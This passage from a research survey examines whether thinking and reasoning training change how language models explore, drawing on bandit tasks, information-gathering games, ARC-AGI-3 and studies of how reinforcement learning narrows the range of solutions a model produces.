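| Gemini-2.0-flash | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | 0.21 | −0.71 | 0.64 |
| o3-mini | 0.07 | 0.38 | 2.34 | 1.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 2.11 |

For people, w₂ was 0.14 and w₃ was 0.88. Thinking raised w₂ in all five models. It clearly raised w₃ in three, left it almost unchanged in GPT-4o-mini and lowered it in o3-mini. Without thinking, V3 gave a one-point lead less weight as it learned more about the machines, whereas a sensible player would give it more. With thinking, V3 gave the same lead about five times as much weight late in the game, with five pulls of each machine, as it did after the first pull. Switching from φ to these weights therefore doesn't remove the conflict.

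Differences between models are a more plausible explanation. GPT-4o-mini's results alone would have supported Xiong and colleagues' finding, because thinking raised its β by 40% while w₂ stayed close to zero and w₃ hardly changed. If most of their ten models behave like GPT-4o-mini, the two studies would disagree only about how typical it is. The difference can't simply be between open and closed models, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of V3, which had the largest rise in φ of any model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

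The fitted parameters also depend on the task. In a game that starts with no information, a player can get a high φ just by trying every option once, even if it never weighs uncertainty after that. Zhang and colleagues fitted their choice rule to a purely greedy algorithm that pulls each of the two arms once and then always takes the one with the better average. Over 300 rounds, the fit gave a β of 0.70, a φ of 3.3 and a ρ of 12.5. R1's values in the short game have the same pattern, with a high β, a φ of 3.6 and a large ρ.

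R1's regret also fits this reading. A player who tries both machines once and stays with the one that gave more points would lose 13.4 points in total, 11.3 from trying both machines and about 2.1 from picking the wrong one. R1 lost 14.0 and o3-mini at high effort lost 14.1, both within about one and a half standard errors of that total. Zhang and colleagues also measured how fast the noise in choices fades, and on that basis classed o3-mini as *under*-exploring because it settled too early on whichever machine was ahead. That is hard to reconcile with a φ more than twice the human value, unless all the exploration happened at the start.

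Noise also affects the fitted parameters. When the greedy algorithm made a random choice 10% of the time, its φ fell from 3.3 to −4.5 and its β from 0.70 to 0.11. Removing the noise would raise both parameters sharply without changing how the algorithm treats uncertainty. So thinking could in principle produce the rise in φ that Zhang and colleagues report by reducing noise and making choices depend more on value, as Xiong and colleagues describe.

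This is probably only part of the explanation. When it did not think, V3 seems to have skipped the second machine in some games, which the greedy algorithm never does, so V3's behaviour probably did change. When thinking, V3 and both Gemini models also lost at least two points more than the 13.4 they would lose by looking at each machine once. Some of that extra loss may come from looking at a machine a second time, as in the Gemini transcript.

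The horizon task would help to separate these possibilities. Its forced choices show the player both machines, so any remaining preference for the less familiar one must come from something other than a rule of trying everything once. As a human benchmark, *S1CogBench* (2026) reports that people chose the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. A thinking model that only tries each option once should show no such difference, even if its φ in free play is 3 or more.

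My best guess at the truth would be a mixture, but the evidence favours the modest claim.

Thinking reliably helps models use the payoffs they have seen, and it leads some of them to try every option at least once. It is still unclear whether thinking also makes them account for uncertainty from round to round, as UCB does.

### Thinking is not the same as reasoning training

None of the on-off comparisons tests reasoning training, because the weights are the same in both conditions. V3 against R1 comes closer, and it is tempting to credit R1's training with the whole difference between them. But R1 also thinks before every choice, and V3 with chain of thought shows how much of the gap thinking can close without R1's training:

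| Measure | V3, no thinking | V3, chain of thought | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, two machines | −0.22 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| β, two machines | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Regret, four machines | 3,089 | 1,678 | 1,532 |

Asking V3 to think out loud closes about 70% of the gap with R1 in φ and about 90% of the gap in four-armed regret. The remaining difference in regret is well within the margin of error. Only β changes mainly between V3 with thinking and R1, so if R1's training added anything here, it probably made choices more consistent.

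Even the last step doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on hard questions whose answers can be checked reliably. But Zhang and colleagues ran R1 in March 2025 and then tested V3-0324, a later version of V3, in April, so R1's training can't have started from the V3 they tested. The two models therefore differ in more than one stage of training. R1's built-in thinking may also be longer or more careful than the few lines V3 writes when a prompt allows it to think out loud.

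The o3-mini comparison has a different weakness, because low effort still involves thinking. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the effort setting changed the length of reasoning only modestly in the two models it tested, and hardly at all on arithmetic. The setting seems to put an upper limit on reasoning length, while training largely determines the actual length. If o3-mini works the same way, the rise in φ from 1.20 to 2.56 came from a fairly small change in the amount of thinking, and turning thinking off could have a much larger effect.

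With its thinking budget set to zero, the reasoning-trained Gemini-2.5-flash had the lowest β and the highest regret of any language model in the two-armed task. Its regret was 19.7, compared with 11.0 for the older Gemini-2.0-flash, which also answered directly. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that reasoning training harmed direct answers, but there is no sign that the training improved them.

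Reasoning training changes what models write. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking-trained models with instruction-tuned ones in seven families. The thinking-trained models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the model and benchmark, versus 4% to 28% for the instruction-tuned models. They tested hypotheses in 22% to 52% of responses, versus 4% to 18%. Models that acknowledge uncertainty more often might also be more inclined to try an unfamiliar machine, but the benchmarks didn't include such choices, and a model can mention uncertainty without acting on it.

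Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, compared models on Little Alchemy 2, a game where acting on uncertainty is the whole task. Players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Over 500 attempts, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177 elements on average, people 42 and GPT-4o 35. In a regression on the players' choices, o1 showed the strongest preference both for elements it had rarely used and for elements likely to open up many further combinations. GPT-4o and two Llama models almost ignored this potential for further combinations.

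This is a large difference, but o1 differs from GPT-4o in its training as well as in thinking before it chooses. Knowledge could also contribute, since a model that remembers recipes from its training text needs to explore less. Raising the temperature increased the other models' preference for rarely used elements, whereas temperature made no significant difference in Zhang and colleagues' bandit tasks. Higher temperature didn't increase the models' preference for elements with many further uses, and most of the new combinations they tried at high temperature produced nothing.

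## Do reasoning models gather information well when it earns no immediate reward?

In a bandit task, each pull brings both a reward and information, so it can be hard to tell which one the player wanted. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a game in which button presses give information but neither earn nor lose points. One of the four buttons shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the button they think is biased. A correct answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, so players sometimes can't press the one they prefer.

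### Why it pays to press the favourite

Suppose the player presses A and sees red. The probability that A is the biased button rises from 25% to 37.5%, and each of the others falls to about 21%. If one press remains, pressing A again raises the chance of a correct final answer to 44%. Pressing B leaves it at 37.5%, because even a red result would only make B as likely as A. The best button to press is therefore the one that already seems most likely to be biased. Guiomar and colleagues confirmed this for every game length by working backwards from the final answer. A player who follows this strategy and then names the most likely button is right 68% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

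This resembles the greedy rule, which often gets stuck in a bandit task. It works here because a few more presses usually show when the favourite is wrong. The unbiased buttons show green half the time, and each green result cuts a button's odds of being the biased one, relative to any other button, to a fifth of what they were. If the biased button happens to show green on its first press, one green from another button makes the two equally likely again.

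An uncertainty bonus would hurt a player in this game, so a model can do badly by exploring too widely.

### Where people and models lose points

Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall into two parts. They calculate how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the colours the player saw. The gap between this figure and the best possible 68% is the sampling loss, which comes from pressing the wrong buttons. The rest is the inference loss, which comes from drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence.

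They tested 46 people and 28 language models. Eight of the models had a setting for reasoning effort, which the researchers switched between low and high. These are the losses in percentage points:

| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Correct answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Eight reasoning models, low effort | 8 | 14 | 46% |
| Eight reasoning models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 | 60% |

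High effort cut inference loss by 10.9 points on average and sampling loss by only 3.0. At high effort, the models were right about as often as people, but they drew good conclusions from less useful evidence, whereas people pressed nearly the best buttons and then made mistakes in their final answers. All 28 models had a higher sampling loss than people at every setting. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort, with a sampling loss of 2.8 points, came close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

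The models pressed the wrong buttons despite reasoning at length. GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

Comparing 10.9 points with 3.0 somewhat overstates the contrast, though, because bad sampling loses few points in this game. At low effort, GPT-5 chose which buttons to press almost without regard to the evidence, and its poor choices still lost it only 7.3 points. A player who sampled perfectly and then guessed at random would lose 43. High effort removed more than a third of the sampling loss and nearly four fifths of the inference loss.

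The contrast is much smaller on another of the paper's measures, the probability that a chosen button was the biased one given the evidence so far. High effort raised this probability by 21 points for final answers and 18 points for the buttons the models pressed. So thinking did change which buttons the models pressed, though not enough to match people.

The researchers also tested only one version of the game. In a version where spreading presses more widely worked better, the same habits might hurt the models' performance less.

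### What the fitted parameters add

To explain the losses, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model of the choices, much as Zhang and colleagues did for bandits. The model's memory parameter describes how a player weighs old evidence against new. At zero, all evidence counts equally. A forgetful player gives more weight to recent results, and a stubborn one to early results. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then A. GPT-oss-20b behaved stubbornly at low effort and kept favouring C, but at high effort it followed the evidence to A.

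The sampling gain sets how strongly the evidence influences the next press, and this influence grows during the game. Choice sharpness sets how strongly the evidence influences the final answer. If a button has a 60% chance of being the biased one, a player with perfect memory and a sharpness of 1 names it 60% of the time. A player with a very high sharpness always names the button most likely to be biased.

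High effort moved memory towards zero and raised sharpness, but changed the sampling gain less. Sharpness alone accounted for 63% of the differences in inference loss between models. The fitted parameters explained sampling loss much less well. Memory accounted for 27% of the differences and the sampling gain for only 8%, so it is still mostly unclear why the models press the wrong buttons.

Like other comparisons of thinking settings, the comparison of high- and low-effort runs doesn't test the effect of reasoning training. In the paper, "Base" means that a model had to answer with a single token, so that label doesn't isolate the effect of training either. Many of these models are instruction-tuned, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and the appendix tables also use "base" for reasoning models at low effort. Among 19 open-weight models, whether a model was in the paper's "Base", "CoT"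 or "Reasoning" group explained 86% of the differences in success, compared with 9% for model size. But these groups differ in both training and the amount of thinking before each answer.

### Good questions are not enough

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Battleship on an 8×8 board. The player has 40 shots to sink the hidden ships and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. Questions give the player information without using up shots.

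The researchers score each question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the board. Let p be the probability that the true answer is yes, and ε the probability that the partner gets it wrong. Then

gain = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x. With ε set to 0.1, a question that is equally likely to get either answer is worth 0.53 bits. A question with a 10% chance of a yes is worth 0.21 bits, and one whose answer the player could already work out is worth nothing.

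About 18.5% of the questions from Llama-4-Scout, a small model without built-in thinking, were worthless in this sense, compared with 14.6% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 and people rarely asked such questions. The weaker models used nearly all their questions, and Llama tended to ask them at the start. GPT-5 and people asked about eight per game and saved some for later, when they could use what their shots had revealed. Llama scored 0.367, GPT-4o 0.450 and GPT-5 0.716 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many shots hit with how much of the ships the player found.

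Grand and colleagues then had a program sample up to ten questions from the model each turn and pick the most informative. Worthless questions almost disappeared, but the scores of the two weaker models, Llama and GPT-4o, rose by less than 0.03. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, their scores rose to 0.764 and 0.782. So the weaker models' main problem was failing to turn the answers into good shots, rather than asking poor questions. GPT-5 gained little from help with questions or shots, perhaps because it was already choosing both well.

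Harris and Slivkins tested exploring and exploiting separately, and also found that models had trouble using information. In the exploiting tests, every model did worse than a simple linear regression, even where the true relationship wasn't linear. Summaries and tools helped the non-reasoning models considerably on tasks of medium difficulty, but not enough to match the regression. In the exploring tests, models were useful when there were many options that had meanings, because they could suggest sensible ones to try. That skill depends on general knowledge, so it wouldn't help them choose between buttons labelled A to D.

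Grams and colleagues likewise separate rewards a model never discovers from rewards it discovers but doesn't use. Of the 11 models they tested, only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro left less undiscovered than a player who moved at random. Only o1-mini is a reasoning model, so reasoning training isn't necessary for exploring better than chance. In one set of games, Mistral Large lost 0.07 by failing to discover rewards and 0.26 by failing to use the ones it had found.

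### Searches with traps

Models can have more trouble finding information when a task offers an attractive early result. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three such tasks in *Failing to Explore*. In each, the model has a fixed number of queries and its score is the best result it finds, so a disappointing query uses up one attempt but doesn't lower the score.

In the hidden-peak task, the model looks for the highest point of an unknown curve, which has one tall, narrow peak and seven low hills. In the tree task, some branches look good at first but end badly, and others do the opposite. In the logic task, the model sets 15 true-or-false variables, and most of the score depends on getting four particular variables right together. Small adjustments reveal almost nothing about the right values for those four, but setting all the variables at random gets them right one time in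 16.

The researchers compared models with a short program for each task. The program for the hidden-peak task, for example, spends 80% of its queries across the whole range and the rest near the best point found. These are the scores with 48 queries, as a share of the best possible:

| Player | Hidden peak | Tree | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
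| GPT-5-nano, minimal effort | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal effort | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The programs beat every model in the table. More thinking raised three of the nine scores and lowered six, though some of the changes were tiny. In failed runs by another model, Qwen2.5-7B, JafariRaviz and colleagues found that after six queries spread across the curve, the model spent the other 42 near low hills. In the tree, it followed whatever branch it entered to the end.

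Splitting 48 queries into four separate attempts of 12 raised GPT-5's score on the tree from 0.63 to 0.94, and GPT-5-nano's score on the hidden peak from 0.48 to 0.96 at medium effort. A good searcher would gain nothing from the split, because it could make the same 48 queries in a single attempt. But splitting can help a model that commits early. For example, if such a model succeeds 30% of the time with 48 queries and 15% of the time with 12, at least one of four short attempts will succeed 48% of the time.

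Replacing the history with periodic summaries also raised Qwen2.5-7B from 0.33 to 0.62 on the hidden peak. But the summaries included a list of gaps in the range the model had searched and a question about whether it was stuck, so the model got advice on exploring as well as a condensed history.

These results don't show how well a frontier model explores when it thinks at length. GPT-5 ran only at minimal effort, and Qwen3-8B was limited to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The people who wrote the programs also knew that the tasks contained traps.

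### Remembering what has failed

The open-ended game Little Alchemy 2 tests exploration over a longer period. Only about 1.3% of the possible combinations of elements produce anything, so a player has to remember failures and guess which untried combinations make sense. GPT-4o discovered fewer elements than people did. Pan and colleagues tried to improve its performance by asking it to reason step by step, check its past attempts and be more creative. It then found 43 elements on average, not significantly more than before, and it kept repeating old combinations.

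DeepSeek-R1 reached roughly the human level. In attempt 200, it reviewed its elements and earlier failures, found that it had not yet combined "city" with "water", and suggested that this might produce a port. The combination failed, but it was sensible to test. R1 repeated itself less than the non-reasoning models, but more of its new combinations failed than people's or o1's.

Pan and colleagues attribute the gap between GPT-4o and R1 to depth of reasoning, since GPT-4o reasoned much more quickly and in less detail, even when prompted to reason. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a prompt can't always replace training. But GPT-4o and R1 differ in far more than reasoning training. The researchers' evidence from inside a model comes from Llama 3.1, which has no reasoning training. In its 70-billion-parameter version, the signals that best matched the model's choice and how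 little it had used an element appeared in the first two layers, while the signal that best matched an element's usefulness in later combinations appeared in layer 72. They conclude that such models choose too early, although these correlations alone can't prove it.

### Games with no instructions

Newer models do far better than older ones on at least one demanding test of exploration. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to win.

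For each level, the score is

(actions a typical person needed / actions the model needed)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and a run ends if the model uses five times as many. Later levels count for more. Trying things at random is useless, because the designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

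At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. That score is probably also from the adapted setup, because the page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches Astra's score on that setup.

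The two setups differ in what a model can remember, and a model that keeps forgetting what it has learned gains little from even good experiments. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. The Decoder reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July, when the official setup discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the tripled scores to keeping that reasoning and condensing old context.

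Reasoning effort had very different effects in the two setups. These are GPT-6 Astra's scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made little difference with the adapted setup. With the standard setup, more effort generally helped, but setting effort to none gave better results than setting it to low, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible notes, which the standard setup keeps.

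### What a high score shows about exploration

On the adapted setup at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. To do this, it almost certainly had to learn the rules from a few well-chosen actions. This is strong evidence that some current models can explore efficiently, at least in worlds like these.

However, the score does not separate exploring from carrying out a plan. Suppose a person takes 20 actions to work out the rules and 20 more to win. A model that takes 30 to work out the rules and 10 to win gets the same score, though it explored less efficiently. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected even successful models to need many more exploratory actions than people.

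The games are also deterministic, so a player can learn what a key does from one press. In Guiomar and colleagues' game, a single press reveals very little, and the player has to decide which uncertain result is worth checking again. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show that a model would choose the right buttons in their game. The OpenAI models Guiomar and colleagues tested were no newer than the GPT-5 generation, so current models may have closed that gap too.

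Skill at inferring rules from given examples doesn't guarantee skill at discovering them by acting. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, models infer a rule from examples. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on that test and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Limited memory between actions could explain part of the difference.

These scores don't show which stage of training taught the best models to explore, because ARC Prize lists finished models, not versions of one model from before and after instruction tuning or reasoning training. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra may differ in size, data and every stage of training. Developers could also have trained their models on similar games, which would teach exploration directly. *ARC-AGI-3* discusses this risk, and its test games are kept private and designed to be unlike the public ones to limit it.

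## Does reasoning training narrow what a model tries?

Studies that compare one model before and after reasoning training mostly use mathematics and code. They measure the variety of a model's answers, not how it chooses from one round to the next, and usually do so by counting how many problems it can solve given hundreds of attempts at each. They generally find that training makes a model much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. Many also find that the trained model no longer solves some problems that it occasionally solved before.

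### How rewarding success reduces variety

Many of these studies train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It scores each attempt by taking its reward (1 if correct, 0 if not), subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, those two score +1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training then makes the attempts with positive scores more probable and the others less probable.

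If all eight attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A solution the model finds 1% of the time is absent from 92% of groups of eight attempts.

Training can also make common solutions more likely and equally good rare ones less likely. Suppose a model takes a common correct route through a problem 50% of the time, a rare correct route 10% of the time and a wrong route 40% of the time. In a simplified version of the training, the push on each route is its probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If correct routes earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.6, so the common correct route gets a push of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, the rare one 0.04 and the wrong one −0.24. One large step, with a learning rate of 5, changes the probabilities to about 84.9%, 7.6% and 7.5%, so the rare correct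 route becomes less likely even though it always earns the full reward.

With a KL penalty, the optimal tuned model would keep the two correct routes at their original ratio of five to one. But reasoning training often omits the penalty, and it stops long before the model reaches an optimum.

Entropy in this example falls from 0.94 to 0.53 nats. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the general rule for a small step:

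change in H ≈ −η · Cov(log p(a), p(a)·A(a))

Here H is the entropy of the next token, p(a) is the probability of token a, A(a) is its advantage and η is the learning rate. Entropy falls when the tokens that earn reward tend to be the ones that are already probable. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy temporarily. If the right option starts at 10% and the wrong one at 90%, entropy rises until they are equal, then falls as the right one becomes more likely.

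Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. Entropy dropped sharply near the start in runs that took no steps to preserve it. According to a blog summary of the paper, entropy fell 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains by then.

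Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to these runs:

R = −a·e^H + b

R is the test score, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. The score is 0.16 when entropy is 1, 0.37 when it is 0.5 and 0.50 when it reaches zero. The first half-unit drop in entropy therefore raises the score by 0.21, and the second raises it by only 0.13. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the highest score the formula allows is b − a. According to the blog summary, constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

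The curve describes ordinary runs well, but it doesn't prove that low entropy causes the ceiling. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports entropy changes that contradict the covariance prediction and depend on clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes some runs in which low entropy was productive, and one in which entropy stayed high while accuracy zigzagged. Token entropy can even rise while final answers become less varied, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found for some models in *The Invisible Leash?*

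### Counting successes over many attempts

Most of the dispute about narrowing concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers to the problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The standard estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

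where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain no correct answer. If one answer in ten is correct, half of all possible sets of five include it, so pass@5 is 0.5. Putting the observed 10% straight into the first formula gives 0.41, and that shortcut is too low on average.

Averaged over many problems, pass@k can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose training changes a model's probability of solving one problem from 0.02 to 0, and another from 0.30 to 0.90. Average accuracy rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but pass@k falls when k is large because the model can no longer solve the first problem.

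| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the untrained one overtakes it at seven attempts. More attempts can't help the trained model because it never solves the first problem.

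### The starting model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover in mathematics, code and image-based problems. The mathematics experiments started from base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while the code and image experiments started from models that had already been instruction-tuned or trained on another model's reasoning.

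The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 steadily fell.

The trained models also didn't seem to be solving problems in a new way. The base model solved nearly all the problems they solved on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. It also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions on the two problems for which Yue and colleagues checked this.

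Changing the training algorithm made little difference. Across six algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy stayed 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy improved its pass@k slightly, but it still scored below the base model.

The losses may be concentrated on problems that the starting model seldom solves. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad mathematics three times and sorted the problems by how often the starting model solved them. Overall pass@256 fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. But on problems that the starting model solved in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts, pass@256 fell by 39 points. The size of that drop is doubtful, because the paper counts 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 overall.

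Training can make a model worse at a problem it learns nothing from, because all problems share the same weights. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* tracked a model's answers to problems it had not yet solved during training, and found fewer distinct answers than the starting model gave in the same number of attempts. The tendency to settle on one answer had spread from the solved problems to the unsolved ones. The training runs also solved fewer of the training problems in total than repeated sampling from the starting model did.

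### Does longer training help?

One reply is that most of these experiments stopped too soon. ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, trains for much longer and takes several steps to keep entropy from collapsing. For example, it uses a KL penalty but periodically resets the penalty's reference model, so that training can keep moving away from the original model. ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning (a method called distillation), rather than from a plain text predictor.

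Wu and colleagues compared ProRL with its starting model on individual problems, using between about 1,000 and 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model never did, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

The results varied widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on its first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training seems to make some new solutions reachable in practice, though in these tests it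 lost more solutions than it gained. The starting model may also have been able to solve some of the problems counted as new, since a model that fails all 8,192 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.04%.

Training on worked solutions can avoid the loss. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either supervised learning or reinforcement learning on the same dataset. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the supervised model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). Yue and colleagues also found that distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k at every k they plotted. A teacher's solutions can show the student approaches it would almost never sample on its own.

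### How much of pass@k is luck?

Critics of pass@k object that a model can reach the right answer by luck, especially in hundreds of attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task with only 30 possible answers, on which the base model reached a perfect pass@k with 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among 30 answers would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 99% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends keeping k between 2 and 32.

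Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. Under the stricter count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Ordinary pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries 64% of the time.

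Their explanation is that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, so rewarding only the final answer still favours correct reasoning on average. But it also rewards flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Late in their own training run, many correct answers to easy training problems still came with faulty reasoning.

The objection is good, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Wen and colleagues saw a much weaker effect on two easier benchmarks and no improvement on Minerva. They also used a small reasoning model to judge the reasoning, and such a model may rate solutions written in its own style more highly, though they checked some of its judgments by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, and found at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that their base model got right. They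 found the same crossover in code, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

Some of the base models' advantage in mathematics is luck, particularly at very large k, but the results on code suggest that some of it is real.

### When the model can look things up

The pattern may differ when a model can gather information before it answers. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to search a small set of paragraphs for up to five rounds. The model they call "base" is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality.

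With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the starting agent solved 77 and the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. The gap widened as the number of attempts grew, whereas in mathematics it usually closes. Supervised training on expert searches for the same practice questions lowered the total to 73.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what an agent can do. The four-point gain is weak evidence for that, since it comes from five questions gained and one lost. If training had no effect and each change were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The comparison with supervised training is stronger evidence, because only the reinforcement-learning agent solved nine of the questions, while only the supervised agent solved one.

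Most of the improvement came from how the agent used the paragraphs it retrieved, and less from what it searched for. Guiomar and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in their four-button experiment, although they compared thinking settings, not training stages.

### Rewarding exploration during training

If training narrows a model because it pays only for correct answers, an obvious remedy is to pay for something else as well. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* borrows the idea behind UCB and adds a bonus for answers that have seldom come up. For an answer that the model has given N times to a question, the bonus is

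bonus = √(1/N)

Counting this way is practical for final answers, since even a large number of samples contained fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. It wouldn't work for whole solutions, because almost every one is unique.

The plain bonus helped models solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve test results. The paper suggests this is because UCB retries a slot machine after a bad payoff that may have been bad luck, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is always wrong. The paper therefore subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, a new answer gets +0.5, an answer on its fourth appearance gets nothing and one on its sixteenth loses 0.25. Another version penalises repeated answers within the same batch of attempts. Both versions did better than GRPO on nearly every test measure from pass@1 to pass@32, for an instruction-tuned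 Llama model and a Qwen base model.

Two attempts can reach the same answer by different methods, and a count of final answers misses this. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They average these over a response to get a vector h, and the bonus is

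bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over the group

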